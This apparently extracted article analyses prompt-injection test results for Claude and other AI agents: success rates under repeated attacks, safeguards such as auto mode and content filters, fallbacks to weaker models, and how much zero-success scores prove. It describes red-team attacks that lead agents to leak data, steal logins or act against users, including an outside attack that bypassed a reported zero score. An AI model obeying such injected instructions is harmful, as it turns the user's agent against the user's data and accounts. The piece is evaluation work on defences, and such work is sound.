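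The same model looked much weaker on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% when the attacker had ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower, presumably because the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

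The 1.4% and the 63% are both fair descriptions of Opus 4.5. The first is the rate per attempt for the browser extension with its new safeguards, and the second is the rate on a different set of tasks when 100 attempts are allowed.

### Tests that kept changing

Anthropic changed its tests several times over the next ten months, so its figures don't form a single trend. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the Fable 5.1 card also has 14 computer-use scenarios, so both are probably based on only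 14 scenarios.

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, resisted nearly every attack in an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. Single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's results. A benchmark can't measure much further progress once a model does this well, and Anthropic has since moved to a newer one from Gray Swan.

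Newer models weren't always harder to fool. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though it said its safeguards closed the gap in practice. For the Opus 4.8 release, it ran its first live bug bounty for prompt injection, a one-week programme that rewarded people for finding working attacks.

Opus 5 then improved on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to injection. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 might have solved the problem. By September, Anthropic was using a set of 110 browser scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of these without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

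Scores on the newer Gray Swan benchmark also changed. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. In the September card, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in the meantime. Comparing Opus 5's old score with another model's new one would be misleading.

Gray Swan also found a mistake in its tests for earlier cards. Some runs that the cards labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it acted. The September card corrects this.

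### Fable 5.1 in the browser

For the September browser test, Anthropic built 110 environments and kept them out of the models' training. Each contains an attack by a professional red teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The attack appears in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always encounters it. A program in each environment checks whether the attack succeeded. The attacker gets ten attempts per scenario.

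Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork, one of its products that can use a browser. It tested them first without safeguards and then with auto mode, which combines a content filter with an action check.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios lost, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios lost, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
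| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

Cowork always runs the content filter, so no customer uses the configuration without safeguards. The card has no browser result for the filter alone, which is what people use when they run Cowork with auto mode off. Their result presumably lies between the two reported results. The table also leaves out harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often auto mode interrupted useful work.

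Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 1.8% of the scenarios. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++*, which could revise its text, succeeded against the same model on about 31% of tasks overall and 8% of those that required an unwanted change. The tasks in the two tests differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the revisions. Anthropic's red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer models, so those models faced only fixed attacks.

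### How much a zero can prove

A score of 0 out of 110 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that, within ten attempts, attacks of this kind would succeed in a share p of all similar scenarios. The chance that a test with 110 independent scenarios finds no success is

(1 − p)¹¹⁰

If attacks succeed at a true rate of p, the probability of seeing no successes in 110 scenarios falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/110), or about 2.7%. The result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to that value. Even if attacks succeeded in 1% of scenarios, about one test in three would record no successes. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

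Lowering the limit to about 0.27% by counting all 1,100 attempts would be justified only if the ten attempts in each scenario were independent. The results without safeguards suggest that they weren't. Fable 5.1's 29 successful attacks all fell in ten scenarios, whereas a random spread would have put them in about 26. In those ten scenarios, 29 of the 100 attempts succeeded, so an attacker who finds a vulnerable scenario has a much better chance than the 2.64% average.

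The improvement with auto mode is very unlikely to be luck. In ten scenarios, the attack succeeded in only one of the two conditions, and each time it was the one without safeguards. If auto mode made no difference, either condition would have been equally likely each time, and the chance of this result would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. However, the test is too small to show whether the difference between Fable 5.1 (0 of 110) and Fable 5 (1 of 110) is more than chance.

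The 2.7% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios. It is valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, but a real attacker can look for different ones. It also applies only once the agent has met an attack, so it isn't the risk per page or per errand.

### When an older model answers

People who choose Fable 5.1 sometimes get an answer from another model. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology content. When one of them blocks a request, the product can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. These fallbacks account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test without safeguards.

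The card gives the share of attempts in which each fallback occurred. Readers can estimate a success rate for each model from those shares.

| Model that handled the attempt | Share of attempts | Successful attacks | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 itself | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 1 | 2% |

One safeguard therefore seems to have weakened another. The cyber classifier is meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1, but it passed some attacks to Opus 4.8, which was easier to fool. The attacks may also have suited Opus 4.8 unusually well, because the red teamers had practised on its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

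The estimates don't show what would have happened if Fable 5.1 had handled every request itself, because the classifier determines which requests go to another model, and attacks that trigger it may be more dangerous than the rest. With auto mode on, fallbacks didn't affect Fable 5.1's result, but the one successful attack on Fable 5 came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

### The same tasks with a stronger attacker

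The card also covers agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. For these tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios used in the tests. Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. In the table, "safeguards" means auto mode for the browser tests and the content filter alone for the others.

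| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |
| Computer use | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

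The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan changed only the attacker, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The effect is even clearer for Opus 5. Without safeguards and with its reasoning on, it followed 2.68% of the earlier attacker's injections and 90.93% of the stronger attacker's. Opus 5 would have looked quite secure if Gray Swan had tested it only against the earlier attacker.

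The content filter blocked most of the stronger attacks on Fable 5.1 but fully protected only two of the 38 scenarios. An attacker needs about eight tries on average at a success rate of 12.80%, compared with about two at 56.87%. These averages are rough because some scenarios were harder than others.

How much the filter helped also depended on the model it protected. It reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by 80% against Opus 5 but by only 19% against Sonnet 5, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps the few attacks that could fool Sonnet 5 were also the hardest for the filter to detect. The card says that an attack must defeat the content filter and the action check "independently", but this result is a reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently of each other.

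Fallbacks distort the coding results even more than the browser results. In the tests of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests with the earlier attacker and about 64% with the stronger one. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests with the earlier attacker and 2,826 with the stronger one. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have sent the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

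Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test rather than what it expects in practice. The coding figures also leave out the action check that auto mode would add. They don't show how often web agents will fail, but they are a reason for caution about the browser result, because Anthropic hasn't published a browser test of auto mode against an attacker trained this way.

### Gray Swan's comparison between developers

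The Gray Swan benchmark is one of the few tests that cover several developers' models. Gray Swan made it with government institutes in the UK and the US and with model developers. The benchmark grew out of public competitions, including the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. The company removed duplicates, kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, and replayed them in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

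The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

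The scenarios cover coding, software tools and computer use. Computer use is the closest to browsing, so its result is more relevant to web agents than the overall 1.0%. In computer use, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, while they succeeded 0.3% of the time in coding and never with software tools. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 don't explain Fable 5.1's good score, since attacks succeeded about equally rarely on requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on those that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

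The comparison isn't quite even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against injection but with Anthropic's usual blocking classifiers. It tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Models that contestants attacked in the competitions also tend to do worse, because the attacks fit them more closely, so Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets.

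These differences could explain a small gap, but probably not the gap between 1.0% and 24% or more. The benchmark is evidence that Claude models were more resistant to known attacks in September 2026, but it is weaker evidence about their resistance to new ones.

### Newer models and other developers' figures

Anthropic has released two major models since that card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), mentions only the improvement.

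Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Fable 5.1 results describe a model that Anthropic has already replaced. The new model's card has its own section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics of a long review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's published scores show that its recent model GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. That rate is close to the 2.64% for Fable 5.1 without safeguards, but the similarity means little because the two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure describes a model without the confirmation prompts and other safeguards that an agent product would add.

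Google's most relevant figure comes from Kurakin and colleagues, whose attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with Google's outside defences switched on, but their tests used simulated software tools rather than Chrome. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe* papers likewise test filters and models, not the Comet browser as customers use it. None of these results can be compared with Anthropic's 0% to decide which browser is safest.

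*FrontierBreach*, a recent benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models from many developers. It uses attacks generated from real incidents and planted in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has managed. PromptArmor benefits from finding weaknesses, just as developers benefit from low scores, and the benchmark covers business tasks, not browser use. Still, outsiders can evidently find weaknesses in even the newest models.

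### Outside tests of shipped products

In a June 2026 demonstration reported by Mascellino, LayerX stole login details by tricking browsers that people were already using, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Harper (2026) covered the same research a week later in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

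The demonstration is useful because it tested complete products, with whatever safeguards their developers had installed. Its outcome was also serious, since a stolen password can do much more damage than a false price. But it doesn't give a success rate, and it describes the products as they were that month. Atlas has since been retired, so nobody can repeat the test on that browser.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure faults that appear without any attack. For example, Michael and Roesner found missing permission requests, and Wang and colleagues found transfers of data between sites. Either fault could make a successful attack more harmful.

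The clearest conflict between a developer's score and an outside result concerns auto mode in Claude Code. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried his own attack, in which the user made an ordinary request to summarise a web page. It succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

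By the same calculation as before, zero successes in 72 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.1%. Rehberger's result is far above that limit, but it doesn't show that the firm made a mistake, because the limit applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Rehberger used a different kind of attack, which had no planted instruction for a filter to find, and each step looked like a reasonable part of the task.

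His percentage is also uncertain. If seven of ten runs had succeeded, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The exact figure hardly matters to a user, because even 35% would be far too high. The number of other attacks of this kind matters more, and one demonstration isn't enough to estimate it.

Heaton argues that such scores usually support a much narrower claim than readers assume, but doesn't accuse Anthropic of publishing a dishonest number. This argument seems fair. Anthropic's test is good evidence that auto mode stops a range of planted instructions, but Rehberger's attack shows that auto mode doesn't protect users from everything a web page can do to an agent.

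### How a product can score both zero and 80%

Suppose a product always stops 999 of 1,000 possible kinds of attack and never stops the last. If a developer tests 110 kinds chosen at random, there is an 89% chance that the developer will miss the one that works and report an attack success rate of zero. A researcher who finds that kind will report a rate of 100% for the same product, and both results will be correct.

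Real tests also differ in the products, models and settings they cover. Anthropic's 0% result in the browser applies to Fable 5.1 in Cowork, with auto mode on, against attacks developed on an older model. LayerX tested other companies' browsers, and Rehberger tested a programming agent. Changing the model or a setting, or falling back to Opus 4.8, might alter any of these results.

The two kinds of tester also choose their attacks differently. A developer decides on a set of attacks and counts both the successes and the failures. A researcher trying to show that a product is vulnerable keeps looking until an attack works, and may not say how many failed first. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the product is weak, as one success in five attempts would suggest, or strong, as one in 5,000 would suggest.

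Users can still learn more about their immediate risk from a demonstration than from an average. Once an attack is public, other people can copy it, and the share of real attacks that use it may grow quickly until the developer fixes the weakness. After the fix, the demonstration may no longer work. A later score from the developer can confirm the fix only if the new test includes that attack.
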